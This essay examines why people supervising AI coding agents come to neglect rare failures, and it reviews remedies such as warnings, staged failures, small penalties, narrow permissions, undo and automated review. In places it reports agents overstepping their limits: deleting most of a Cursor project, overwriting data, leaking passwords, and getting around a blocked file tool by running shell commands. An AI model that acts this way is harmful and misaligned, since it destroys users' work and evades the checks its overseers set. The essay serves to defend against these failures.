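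This loss is far closer in rarity to a serious agent failure than the losses in most button experiments. The analysis included only people who had not seen it happen, so by the 51st click they had all received the same warning without ever seeing the loss. In the second half, people who got the warning late still took the gamble about 19 percentage points more often than people who got it early, though the order of warning and experience shouldn't matter to someone who reasons consistently.

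That result fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The two groups had also seen different outcomes, because people warned early clicked the risky button less. A second experiment therefore showed everyone what both buttons paid. People took the gamble in 80% of the later rounds after a late warning and 53% after an early one. In a third experiment, where nobody could see any loss until the end of the session, the figures were 71% after a late warning and 46% after an early one.

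A late warning still reduced risk-taking. In the first experiment, people took the gamble 84% of the time before they read the warning and roughly 63% afterwards.

Part of the difference came from habit, since people tended to repeat their recent choices and those who got the late warning had mostly been gambling. Barron and colleagues estimate that habit explained about 80% of the difference on the 51st click but only 10% to 30% of it over the whole second half. Apart from habit, people also seemed to give more weight to the early warning. By the 100th click, when the experiment ended, the estimated difference had shrunk from about 35 points to about 20, and nobody knows how long it would have lasted.

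Reading the warning early helped only if people then had to make decisions. In a fourth experiment, participants spent the first 50 rounds watching outcomes without making choices. The timing of the warning then made no significant difference, and even those who had read it at the start later took the gamble 77% of the time. A developer who reads about an agent's risks and then watches two weeks of flawless demonstrations is in a similar position.

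The best time to disclose an agent's risks is therefore probably when the user first chooses a mode or grants a type of access. After 750 clean sessions, a warning about live databases is still early in a sense if the developer sees it just before the agent first accesses one. The experiments didn't test this, because the risk stayed the same throughout.

A company that warns users before it has finished testing will sometimes be wrong. But while it tests, users gain more experience without a failure, which may make them take the eventual warning less seriously.

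Something similar may have happened with cisapride, a stomach drug. After US regulators ordered a strong warning on its label in 1995, use fell by 17% among first-time users and rose by 2% among repeat users, according to a study that Barron and colleagues cite. But repeat users had more reason to continue than the button-clickers did. The button was equally dangerous for everyone, whereas someone who has taken a drug safely for a year has some reason to think they tolerate it.

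Other experiments only partly agree about timing. *Better early than never*, which reports three experiments with 1,037 people, also found that descriptions of a risk had more influence before experience than after it. *Timing of descriptions shapes experience-based risky choice* (Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and Harvey, 2020) found the same when people saw only the payoff of the option they chose, but when they saw both payoffs, descriptions had more influence after longer experience. The latter result conflicts with the second experiment by Barron and colleagues. In an experiment summarized in *What influences the impact of warning labels in decisions from description-plus-experience*, the amount of earlier experience made no difference, and warnings could even increase risk-taking, perhaps because some participants had feared something worse than the warning described.

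This disagreement matters for agents because approving a prompt resembles the setup with both payoffs. An early warning is still the safer choice because it also protects people before a late one would arrive.

Participants in these experiments presumably read the warning, but users of a familiar product may not. According to Conzola's *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, one of the most consistent findings in research on warnings is that the better people know a product, the less likely they are to notice, read, recall or obey a warning about it.

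Warnings can also backfire over time. The consumer group Public Citizen described a study of advertisements that mentioned risky side effects. Soon after seeing one, people bought less of the product than people who had seen only its benefits. When two weeks had passed, or delivery was three months away, they bought more than that group, possibly because people forget the details of a frank warning but remember that the seller seemed honest. A warning shown on the day someone installs an agent may therefore need repeating when they make a risky choice, in a form they won't click through out of habit.

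### One session in 2,000, or one user in three

The company behind the agent in the earlier example could tell users that one session in 2,000 ends in serious damage, or that nearly one in three regular users, who run 750 sessions a year, will suffer such damage within a year.

Both statements describe the same risk, but the yearly total gives readers the result of a calculation that few would do in their heads. It is also harder to dismiss after a week without failures. Someone who reads "1 in 2,000" may reasonably ignore the risk for the next session, and then do the same for each of the 749 sessions that follow. These are reasons to expect the total to work better, but they are not evidence from agent users that it does.

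Whether a statistic restores caution seems to depend on what people see afterwards. According to *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, the gap between description and experience for rare outcomes disappeared when people had seen every outcome at least once, or when a description told them that an outcome they had never seen was possible. Most developers already know that an agent can delete a database, so a company's warning that only mentions the possibility may not help, even though this result suggests it would be enough. Erev and colleagues also found that feedback can shift people's choices even when the exact odds stay on the screen.

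A fifth experiment by Barron and colleagues roughly indicates how much influence a description can lose. They showed 50 people the full odds of both buttons in writing and, before these people had seen any outcomes, asked for one decision that would cover 100 rounds. The table compares them with the groups in the first three experiments, who faced the same odds.

| What people had before choosing | How often they chose the gamble |
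|---|---|
| Full written odds, one decision for all 100 rounds | 24% to 28% |
| Warning at the start, then at least 50 harmless rounds | 44% to 53% |
| At least 50 harmless rounds, with the warning after the 50th | about 63% to 80% |

The gamble paid 11.5 cents on average, so the cautious people gave up money. Barron and colleagues argue that the early warning brought people closer to what they would want with full information. That is plausible, but people who read about a rare loss tend to overweight it, so the top row may show too much caution.

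The people in the top row also differed in making a single decision for 100 rounds. A similar approach might help developers who use agents. They could set an agent's permissions for the next month while looking at the yearly risk, instead of judging each command after a long run of harmless ones, but a bad decision would then last for a month.

An average can also mislead. In the earlier example, developers who let the agent change live databases had a 78% chance of serious damage within 750 sessions, while those who used it to edit ordinary files had a chance of about 4%. Telling both groups "one in three" would worry the file editors too much and the database group too little. A useful figure would give the risk of the specific permission the user is about to grant, and only the company is likely to have enough data to estimate it.

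Another way to keep the statistics in view is to involve someone who hasn't personally watched the agent work without incident. *When Experience Meets Description* (2017) reports experiments in which one member of each pair had read about a gamble and the other had sampled it. The pairs reached joint decisions by mutual concession, which reduced their individual biases. Similarly, a colleague who has read the incident reports but doesn't use the agent could help decide what it can access. But the experiments involved gambles, and in an office the experienced user might win the argument instead of compromising.

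### Thousands of runs in ten minutes

If people trust what they have seen more than what they have read, a company could show them many simulated runs of an agent. Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, gave people seven well-known probability puzzles and let them watch simulated outcomes one after another. Even people with no training in statistics reached accurate answers, and many preferred the simulation to a written description.

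Hogarth and Soyer distinguish "kind" experience, which is a valid guide to the odds, from "wicked" experience, which is misleading. A year of using an agent is often wicked experience, because most users see no serious failure. A simulator could be a better guide, but only if it shows users enough failures.

More accurate beliefs don't necessarily make people more cautious. In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite* (Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley, 2013), people divided money between a risky fund and a risk-free one. Those who sampled possible returns put more into the risky fund, and so did those who used a tool that combined sampling with numbers and graphs. The second group also remembered the probability of a loss more accurately.

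Participants in that study could stop sampling when they liked, and did so after 14.5 draws on average. The tool then showed them more. In *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015) made every participant draw 130 yearly returns to rule out unlucky samples. A fall of more than 20% should come up about 12 times in 130 draws, and three-quarters of participants saw between 8 and 16 such falls.

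The 105 students in the main experiment chose an investment after reading about the returns, then chose again after the simulation. On the second choice, 35% picked something riskier and 16% something safer. Bradbury and colleagues found no sign that students were basing their choices on the last few returns they had drawn, and on average students didn't regret the riskier choices. The simulation may have corrected an excessive fear of losses, or its long series of mostly good years may have led students to underweight the bad ones.

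Whether users of agents would become more or less careful probably depends on what they already believed. Someone who had read only about lost databases might relax, while someone who believed that the agent never fails might become more careful. These investment experiments can't confirm the second case, because they didn't test people who had gone a long time without seeing a failure.

An agent simulator would also need far more than 130 draws. With a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, 94% of users would see no failure in 130 simulated sessions and come away with more false reassurance. A user would need about 6,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which would take ten minutes at ten sessions a second.

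A better design would make each draw represent a whole year of use. About six years out of 20 would then include serious damage, and the chance of seeing no bad years in 20 would be about 1 in 1,800. Such a simulator would show the risk without exaggerating it, and a user could finish in a minute. It should probably also make the user choose how much to check each year, because in the fourth warning experiment an early warning didn't help people who only watched outcomes.

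Even then, the simulator would be only as accurate as the failure rate it uses. If a company's logs miss most failures, its simulator will make the agent look safer than it is, no matter how many simulated years the user draws.

### Failures staged on purpose

A trainer can make a machine fail in front of people instead of telling them that it can fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

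The trainers told everyone that the aid might fail and that they should check it. For half the students, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it missed two faults out of ten, and the experimenter made sure they found out.

During the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked that fault until the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. The students with failure experience had also been checking the system more often while the aid reported no problem, making 19 information requests a minute rather than 14.

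When the aid missed another fault later in the test, similar shares of the two groups overlooked it (22% and 18%). By then, the students who had only heard about failures had experienced one too. For a developer, the main argument for rehearsal is that learning the same lesson from a real failure may cost $50,000.

The training had only a narrow effect, however. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students who received false diagnoses during training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Similarly, a developer who has rehearsed a mistaken deletion might still not notice an agent writing a password to a public log.

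Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, studied how long the effect lasts. They ran a similar simulation with 88 students and told them beforehand to always check the aid's diagnoses. For half of the students, the first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Two of the 44 students with an early failure (4.5%) accepted that final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%).

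In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure checked more thoroughly than the others for the full two hours, looking at 97% of the relevant readings compared with 92%. Their trust in the aid partly recovered during that time, but their checking didn't decline. Nobody tested them again later, so the study doesn't show whether the benefit lasts beyond two hours.

The students who saw 20 correct diagnoses before the last one were no more likely to accept it than those who saw 5. This is mild evidence against the idea that people become steadily more careless as they see more correct answers, though 20 cases may be too few to show the effect.

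Checking the readings doesn't always expose a wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong, but four of those five apparently hadn't taken in what they saw. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent people from relying too much on automated advice. In the spacecraft experiments, failure training reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them, which fits that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate".

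A related remedy for overlooking rare targets is practice in which targets are frequent, which helped the airport screeners described earlier. Airports also insert fake weapons into X-ray images during ordinary work. An agent could similarly show a dangerous command occasionally, without running it, and tell the user immediately if they approve it.

Suppose a developer reads 300 prompts a week, of which one in 2,000 is dangerous, and the software adds three fake dangerous commands each week. About 95% of the dangerous commands the developer sees will be fake, and dangerous commands will seem about 21 times as common as they are. Hertwig and Wulff cite research in which just imagining an event made people think it more likely, so frequent drills could lead some developers to overestimate the risk and give up on a useful agent.

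The developer may also start refusing harmless commands. Six such refusals a week, each wasting $5 of time, would cost $30. If each dangerous command could cause a $20,000 loss, catching another tenth of them would save an average of $300 a week, more than the false alarms cost. If only one command in 20,000 is dangerous, the saving falls to $30 and the drill only breaks even, before counting any extra time spent reading.

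People who approve a planted command need feedback. Without it, they could learn that approving is harmless, as students may have learned from the fake app store.

### What has been tried with AI systems

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested help that changes with the user's trust. People answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients, with advice from a simulated AI assistant. After each of 30 problems, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant. Doctors wrongly accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But when their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses.

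The researchers then had the assistant give reasons against its own recommendation when a user's trust was high, and reasons in favor when it was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance, which includes accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice, by up to 38%. Making users pause when their trust was high also made them less likely to accept bad advice. Each version of the experiment had only 20 or 30 people per condition, and the study didn't follow them beyond the 30 problems.

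These assistants gave advice rather than acting, and their advice was wrong about a third of the time. The users also rated their trust after every problem, which would mean another prompt in a coding agent. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behavior instead, but couldn't infer it accurately enough.

Measuring trust might also miss developers who call the agent dangerous and still approve the next command. Basing the pause on what the command could do would be simpler. A ten-second pause before each of 300 weekly prompts would take 50 minutes. If only ten of those commands could delete or publish something, pausing before just those ten would take less than two minutes.

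Some proposals for agents are similar but untested. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. It recommends that developers add friction at strategic points, and that organizations rotate reviewers and train them to recognize fatigue. Rotation would probably help with fatigue, but a fresh reviewer who has also never seen the agent fail may underweight the risk just as much.

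The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closest to testing rehearsed failures with agents. Programmers in it resolved more hidden defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had turned out. Practice could explain some of that improvement, and hidden defects were far more common in the experiment than serious failures are in ordinary use.

Anthropic planted dangerous commands in front of its paid testers to measure their attention. The company could also test whether feedback trains people to be more careful by telling a random half of those who approve such a command what it would have destroyed, then planting another one a month later.

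## Do frequent small consequences and built-in protections work better?

Warnings and drills are meant to change how much weight people give to a rare failure. An employer or software company can instead change what happens in ordinary runs, either by attaching a small penalty to carelessness or by limiting the damage it can do.

### A small cost every time

In the earlier example, skipping a check gained 1 point in 95% of runs and lost 30 in the rest, and a developer who recalled five past runs skipped it 77% of the time. Now suppose an employer deducts an average of 2 points per skipped check. The employer could deduct 2 points every time, or catch only one skipped check in 100 and deduct 200 points for it.

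| Chance that a skipped check brings a penalty | Size of the penalty | How often the developer still skips |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | 2 points | 0% |
| 1 in 2 | 4 points | 15% |
| 1 in 5 | 10 points | 25% |
| 1 in 20 | 40 points | 60% |
| 1 in 100 | 200 points | 74% |

The 2-point penalty turns the usual gain of 1 into a loss of 1, so skipping looks worse in every run the developer can recall. The 200-point penalty has little effect on the developer's choice, because about 95% of samples of five runs don't include that penalty. Someone who averaged a very long record would respond to all five penalties the same way.

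Psychologists call small penalties or reminders that follow nearly every unsafe act "gentle rule enforcement." Erev (2018) explains the idea in terms of regret in *מערכות טכנולוגיות, הסתברות לחרטה ואכיפה ידידותית*, a Hebrew article on workplace safety. Suppose a gamble usually wins one shekel but has a 10% chance of losing ten. People who take it regret it 10% of the time, while people who turn it down miss a win 90% of the time. Gentle enforcement is meant to make people regret the unsafe act most of the time.

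### Buttons, exams and factories

In *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010) had 80 students play in groups of four for 200 rounds. One button always gave 1 point. The other gave 3 points, or nothing if the student was punished for pressing it. Nobody told the students that pressing the second button counted as a rule violation. For some groups, the computer punished one violator per round, so if all four students pressed the second button, each had a 1 in 4 chance of punishment. For the others, it punished every violation until it had used up 200 punishments.

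Students broke the rule in 67% of choices under the first policy and 8% under the second. The second policy also required fewer punishments, about 56 per group compared with more than 190, because students soon stopped breaking the rule.

The same researchers then tried the idea in real exams. Proctors at one university normally began by drawing a seating map, which could support a harsh penalty later but kept them from watching the room. In seven courses, the researchers told the proctors in one of two exam rooms to wait 50 minutes before drawing the map, so that they could give early warnings or move students who looked around. In every course, students in that room rated cheating as less common than students in the other room did. These ratings are only impressions, though, and a proctor who watches the room may deter cheating without penalizing anyone.

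Gentle enforcement fails if most violations go unnoticed. Erev and colleagues simulated learners who faced the same average fine at different rates of detection. Punishing every early violation cut the violation rate from 80% to 11% when the enforcer detected 90% of violations, but only from 60% to 54% when it detected 10%.

Erev also describes a program in 11 Israeli factories. Each worker received 100 tickets for a raffle, with a very small chance of a prize, and lost one ticket whenever a supervisor recorded a violation such as working without safety glasses. Most workers were happy to take part, and safety improved. The main comparison is of protective equipment use before and after the program began, so the meetings that introduced it may explain some of the improvement.

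Such effects may not last. *Evaluating the effects of safety incentives on worker safety behavior control* notes that the benefits of financial safety incentives shrink over time, and Erev and Marx point out that most field tests of behavioral nudges measure only people's first reactions. Human enforcers may also lose interest. Zohar (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, describes three programs that gave supervisors weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety with their workers. Software has the advantage that it can respond to every approval at almost no cost.

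Teodorescu and colleagues (2021) compared frequency and severity more directly. In four studies with 816 people, they tested frequent inspections with small fines against rare inspections with large fines, keeping the average cost the same. Frequent small fines reduced violations more, even when participants knew the size of the large fine in advance. The advantage was greatest when the large fines were very rare, and it disappeared when inspections were moderately common. That fits the small-sample explanation, since even five memories will often include an event that happens a third of the time.

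Criminologists have separately reached a similar view. *How to Punish a Corporation* describes the research on deterrence as largely inconclusive but says that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity.

### Making the safe choice the convenient one

*On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement* (Roth, Plonsky and colleagues, 2020) used a game modeled on a pandemic to separate how often a loss occurs from its average size. Groups of four played 60 rounds and could read the exact odds throughout. A reckless choice usually gained 1 point but had a 2% chance of losing 60. A responsible choice gained nothing and was safe unless someone else in the group was reckless, in which case it also had a 2% chance of losing 60.

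Players chose responsibly 9% of the time. The rate was also 9% in a version where an imaginary alert app fully protected responsible players from everyone else's recklessness. It rose to 85% when each reckless choice instead carried an extra 1.2-point penalty.

In the most informative version, reckless players received a 1.2-point penalty in 95% of cases and a 24-point bonus in the other 5%. Recklessness lowered the average payoff slightly less than in the original game (by 0.16 points instead of 0.22), yet players chose responsibly 60% of the time, which the frequent penalty can explain but the change in average payoffs can't.

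The alert app's failure is weak evidence about warnings, because the app in this experiment removed a danger rather than drawing attention to one. The first-round results also fit poorly with the simple contrast between reading and experience. Only 15% of players with the app chose responsibly in that round, before they had seen any outcomes, so most of them disregarded a rare loss that they had only read about. Roth and colleagues suggest that how an experimenter frames a choice affects whether people overweight described risks.

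A small reward can also draw people away from a reckless option. In *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021) added a third option to the same game, modeled on a health app that usually saves time but occasionally sends its user into quarantine. This option usually paid 2 points but had a 10% chance of losing 19. It was worse on average than behaving responsibly and gave no protection against reckless players.

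Even so, players chose the new option 62% of the time, and reckless choices fell from 91% to 16%. A second experiment gave a similar result, and the two had 312 participants in total. Players apparently ignored the new option's rare loss just as they had ignored the old one, so the same bias now led them to make safer choices.

Plonsky and colleagues also describe a nursing home where employees could use a contact-tracing app. Usage more than tripled once the app saved them a little time each day, and it stayed high for at least four weeks. The result comes from a single workplace, but it is encouraging because the employees had real work to do and could ignore the app.

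The equivalent for AI agents would be a protected mode that is faster to use than an unprotected one. An agent that works in a sandbox without prompting the user already comes close, as long as the sandbox doesn't keep blocking ordinary work.

### When a penalty makes things worse

*Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors* shows how a well-meant penalty can backfire. In its first experiment, 85 people chose among three options. The safe one never lost points. The moderately risky one usually gained 2 points but had a 3% chance of losing 20, and the very risky one usually gained 1.5 but had a 6% chance of losing 20. The researchers then taxed the moderately risky option by subtracting a fixed amount from its usual gain.

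| Tax on the moderately risky option | Chose the safe option | Chose the moderately risky option | Chose the very risky option | Estimated accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 50% | 7% | 1.9% |
| 0.4 points | 58% | 36% | 6% | 1.4% |
| 0.8 points | 63% | 14% | 23% | 1.8% |

The small tax lowered the moderately risky option's usual payoff to 1.6, which was still above the very risky option's 1.5. Most people who gave up the moderately risky option switched to the safe one. The large tax lowered its usual payoff to 1.2, so the very risky option paid more in 94% of rounds. Anyone who remembered only a few ordinary rounds would have preferred the very risky option, even though its accident rate was twice as high.

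A second experiment, with 161 people, compared the same two tax levels. After the first 25 rounds, the larger tax raised the accident rate from about 2.5% to 3.6% when the safe option paid little, and from 1.9% to 2.3% when it paid well. The researchers had expected experience to eliminate this increase when the safe option paid well. In the first experiment, the damage did shrink with practice, and the large tax never made accidents more common than having no tax.

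A developer who oversees an agent has similar options. Reading every prompt is fairly safe, skimming the prompts is riskier, and switching them off is riskier still. A long delay after every prompt would make skimming less attractive, but it might drive people to switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a case in which a user of Cursor, a coding tool, disabled its deletion protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

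A better penalty would apply only to careless approvals of dangerous commands. For example, if reading a prompt takes 30 seconds, the software could hold an irreversible command for 40 seconds when the user approves it within two seconds. Approving the command unread would then take longer than reading the prompt first, and careful readers would not be delayed. During the delay, the software could list the files that the command would delete. The delay would sometimes penalize experts who had recognized a safe command at a glance, and some users would look at their phones until it ended.

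The company would also need to keep users from avoiding the delay by switching to full auto-approve with one click. Nobody appears to have published a test of such penalties on approval prompts. The closest test with AI is the experiment in which a pause made people less likely to accept bad advice. The rest of the evidence comes from games, exams and workplaces.

### What protections would have to stop

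*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* helps in judging protections that work even when the user isn't paying attention. It covers 290 public reports about 13 products, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 207 of them, an agent had done confirmed harm or someone had demonstrated an attack. Agents overwrote or corrupted data in 44% of these 207 cases, deleted it in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. The harm reached beyond the project's own files in 42%.

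The study listed the user's review, or the lack of one, as a cause in 105 of the 290 reports (36%). It listed the software around the AI model, such as its permission rules, as a cause in 218 (75%), and some reports had several causes. A remedy that only made users more careful might therefore have done little in most cases. These percentages cover only reported accidents, and a user who restores a backup in five minutes is less likely to report one.

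Many existing safeguards were easy to get around. In 77 reports, a rule covered the agent's built-in tools but not the commands it could run, so an agent that couldn't open a file with its file reader could print the contents with a command. In 28 reports, the software dropped the user's instructions when it condensed a long record, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox. A reliable limit has to come from something the agent can't bypass, such as the operating system or the account it uses.

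Narrow permissions are the most direct limit of this kind. If the agent's account can't write to the production database, neither a misunderstanding nor a tired user can cause the agent to delete it. In the Singapore Consensus, a July report on research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They add that the evidence for these principles varies considerably, and that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

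Backups and undo limit the damage after a mistake. Where the outcome was known, users could reverse 31% of the losses easily and another 29% with substantial effort. The other 40% were at least partly permanent. Undo can't help with a leaked password, because someone may already have copied it, so secrets need narrow permissions even where everything else has a backup.

### Undo, better prompts and automated review

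YoloFS, a file system from the same research as the 290 reports, combines several of these protections. It puts an agent's changes in a holding area and leaves the real files untouched. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can reverse a mistake. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and keeps or discards them.

YoloFS prompts the developer during the session only when the agent tries to reach a sensitive file that no rule covers. Suppose an agent builds a program that contains a malicious component. An ordinary prompt would show a routine build command, which even a careful developer would approve. YoloFS would let the build start, then ask whether the build may read the file that holds the developer's login key for other computers. The developer is much more likely to notice a problem with the second request.

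On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%), with fewer interruptions for the user. Another 11 test tasks had hidden destructive side effects, and agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of them. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, but they stayed in the holding area, where the user could still reject them.

That last step brings back the original problem in a milder form, because someone who has found nothing wrong in 750 final reviews may stop reading them too. Reviewing once per session is still easier to do well than answering hundreds of prompts, and the review shows what happened to the files instead of what a command might do. YoloFS doesn't cover a remote database or an email the agent has already sent.

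The agents caught eight of the 11 problems when reviewing their own work, which also gives a rough measure of automated review by an AI model. With so few tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 94%.

Even an imperfect reviewer can prevent a lot of damage. If it stopped 80% of serious failures, an agent's failure rate would fall from one in 2,000 sessions to one in 10,000, and the share of users who suffer serious damage within 750 sessions would fall from 31% to 7%. But users would then experience failure even less often, and any dangerous commands that got past the reviewer would be rarer and harder for a person to spot.

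When a developer chooses these protections also matters. *The effect of unpleasant experiences on evaluation and behavior* (Schurr, Rodensky and Erev, 2014) reports that people underweighted rare events in ongoing decisions but not when they were planning. A developer should therefore choose an agent's limits before starting to use it, or at least not during a task that those limits are holding up. Similarly, workers in the factory program agreed to the penalties at a meeting and later faced the temptation to skip their safety glasses.

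Fixed limits can block legitimate work, because nobody can foresee every file an agent will need. The Cursor user's deletion rule blocked a legitimate cleanup job, and the user responded by removing the rule for good. An exception that expired at the end of the job would have allowed the cleanup without leaving the rest of the project exposed.

### Does protection lead people to take more risks?

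People who feel protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid, which is called risk compensation. *Grounded Theory and Social Psychology Approach*, a study of construction workers, describes the theory that workers with better safety equipment may work more dangerously because they trust it to prevent injuries. Some developers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed relaxed when an agent was in a sandbox, but nobody seems to have measured whether such reactions cancel out the protection.

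A user who stops checking an agent's work because of a built-in protection is still safer if the protection catches more failures than the user did. Suppose an agent would do serious damage in one session out of 2,000, but its user catches half of these failures, which reduces the rate to one in 4,000. The user then turns on an automated reviewer and stops checking altogether. If the reviewer catches 80% of the failures, the rate falls to one in 10,000. If it catches only 40%, the rate rises to about one in 3,300, slightly worse than before.

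Wider access could do more harm than lost vigilance. If the user also moves the agent to work where it would fail five times as often, even the better reviewer lets through one serious failure in every 2,000 sessions, twice the original rate. The user might reasonably accept that rate in return for the extra work the agent can do, but only if they realize they are making that trade.

A protection that makes failures smaller is less vulnerable to this reaction than one that makes them rarer. A developer with a tested backup that the agent can't reach has less to lose from a deletion. With an automated reviewer, the main difference is that the developer has seen fewer failures.

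### Do AI reviewers underweight rare events too?

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave two AI models a type of task that psychologists give people. The models chose 100 times between scoring zero for certain and taking a gamble with a 90% chance of winning 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 10. They saw the results of both options after each choice. The gamble loses 0.1 points on average, but people took it in 71% of rounds and the models took it in 74% to 90%, depending on the model and how the researchers presented past results.

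The models' choices seemed to have a different cause. In 81% to 98% of rounds in this task, they picked the option that had just paid more, compared with 67% for people. After a loss, they avoided the gamble for one round and then largely went back to it, without the delayed caution that people show. Showing the models their full record before every choice made one gamble less and the other more.

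The models tested were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, small models from 2024 that are far weaker than today's, and they had to answer with a single letter. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) rated models' decisions more favorably, though it too found that models learn differently from people.

Another later experiment, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models could see how their earlier contracts had turned out, and one model, Sonnet 3.5, began accepting far fewer. But the researchers chose the tasks so that a model would fail about half of them, so the experiment tested learning from common failures. No published study appears to have tested current models on losses as rare as serious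 agent failures.

The bias may matter little for a reviewer that judges each command separately, because it has no run of harmless outcomes to learn from. It could matter more if designers showed the reviewer a long log of safe approvals or trained it on them. Designers could test this by giving the reviewer the same dangerous command after 0, 10 and 1,000 harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues raise the broader concern that people may struggle to verify the oversight once AI systems supervise other AI systems.

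### Ranking the remedies

The table lists the remedies roughly in order of how much a developer should rely on them, based on the evidence for each and how much it requires of the user.

| Remedy | Evidence | Reliance on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions, set before use | Strong in principle, because an agent can't delete what it can't reach, but no controlled trial with users | Low after setup, unless the user loosens them |
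| Backups and undo | Users could reverse 60% of known losses, and YoloFS held back the damage in all 11 test tasks | Low, but no help with leaked secrets |
| Automated review | Agents reversed 8 of 11 planted problems, with unknown performance on very rare ones | Low |
| Frequent small consequences | Large effects in several experiments and some support from exams and factories, but no test with agents | Medium, because the user still has to recognize the danger |
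| Fewer and more informative prompts | Fewer interruptions with YoloFS, but no direct test of whether users catch more | High |
| Rehearsed failures | Fewer missed faults in small simulator experiments, mostly for the kind of failure rehearsed | High |
| Warnings and statistics | Many experiments, with mixed results that depend on timing | High |

Frequent small consequences changed people's choices more than any other remedy here, so they would rank first on behavioral evidence alone. They rank lower because a user who reads every command may still miss the dangerous one. The top two remedies have been tested less with users, but they depend less on users' psychology. For a developer with an hour to spare, the best use of it is to remove the agent's access to anything it doesn't need and make a backup it can't reach.
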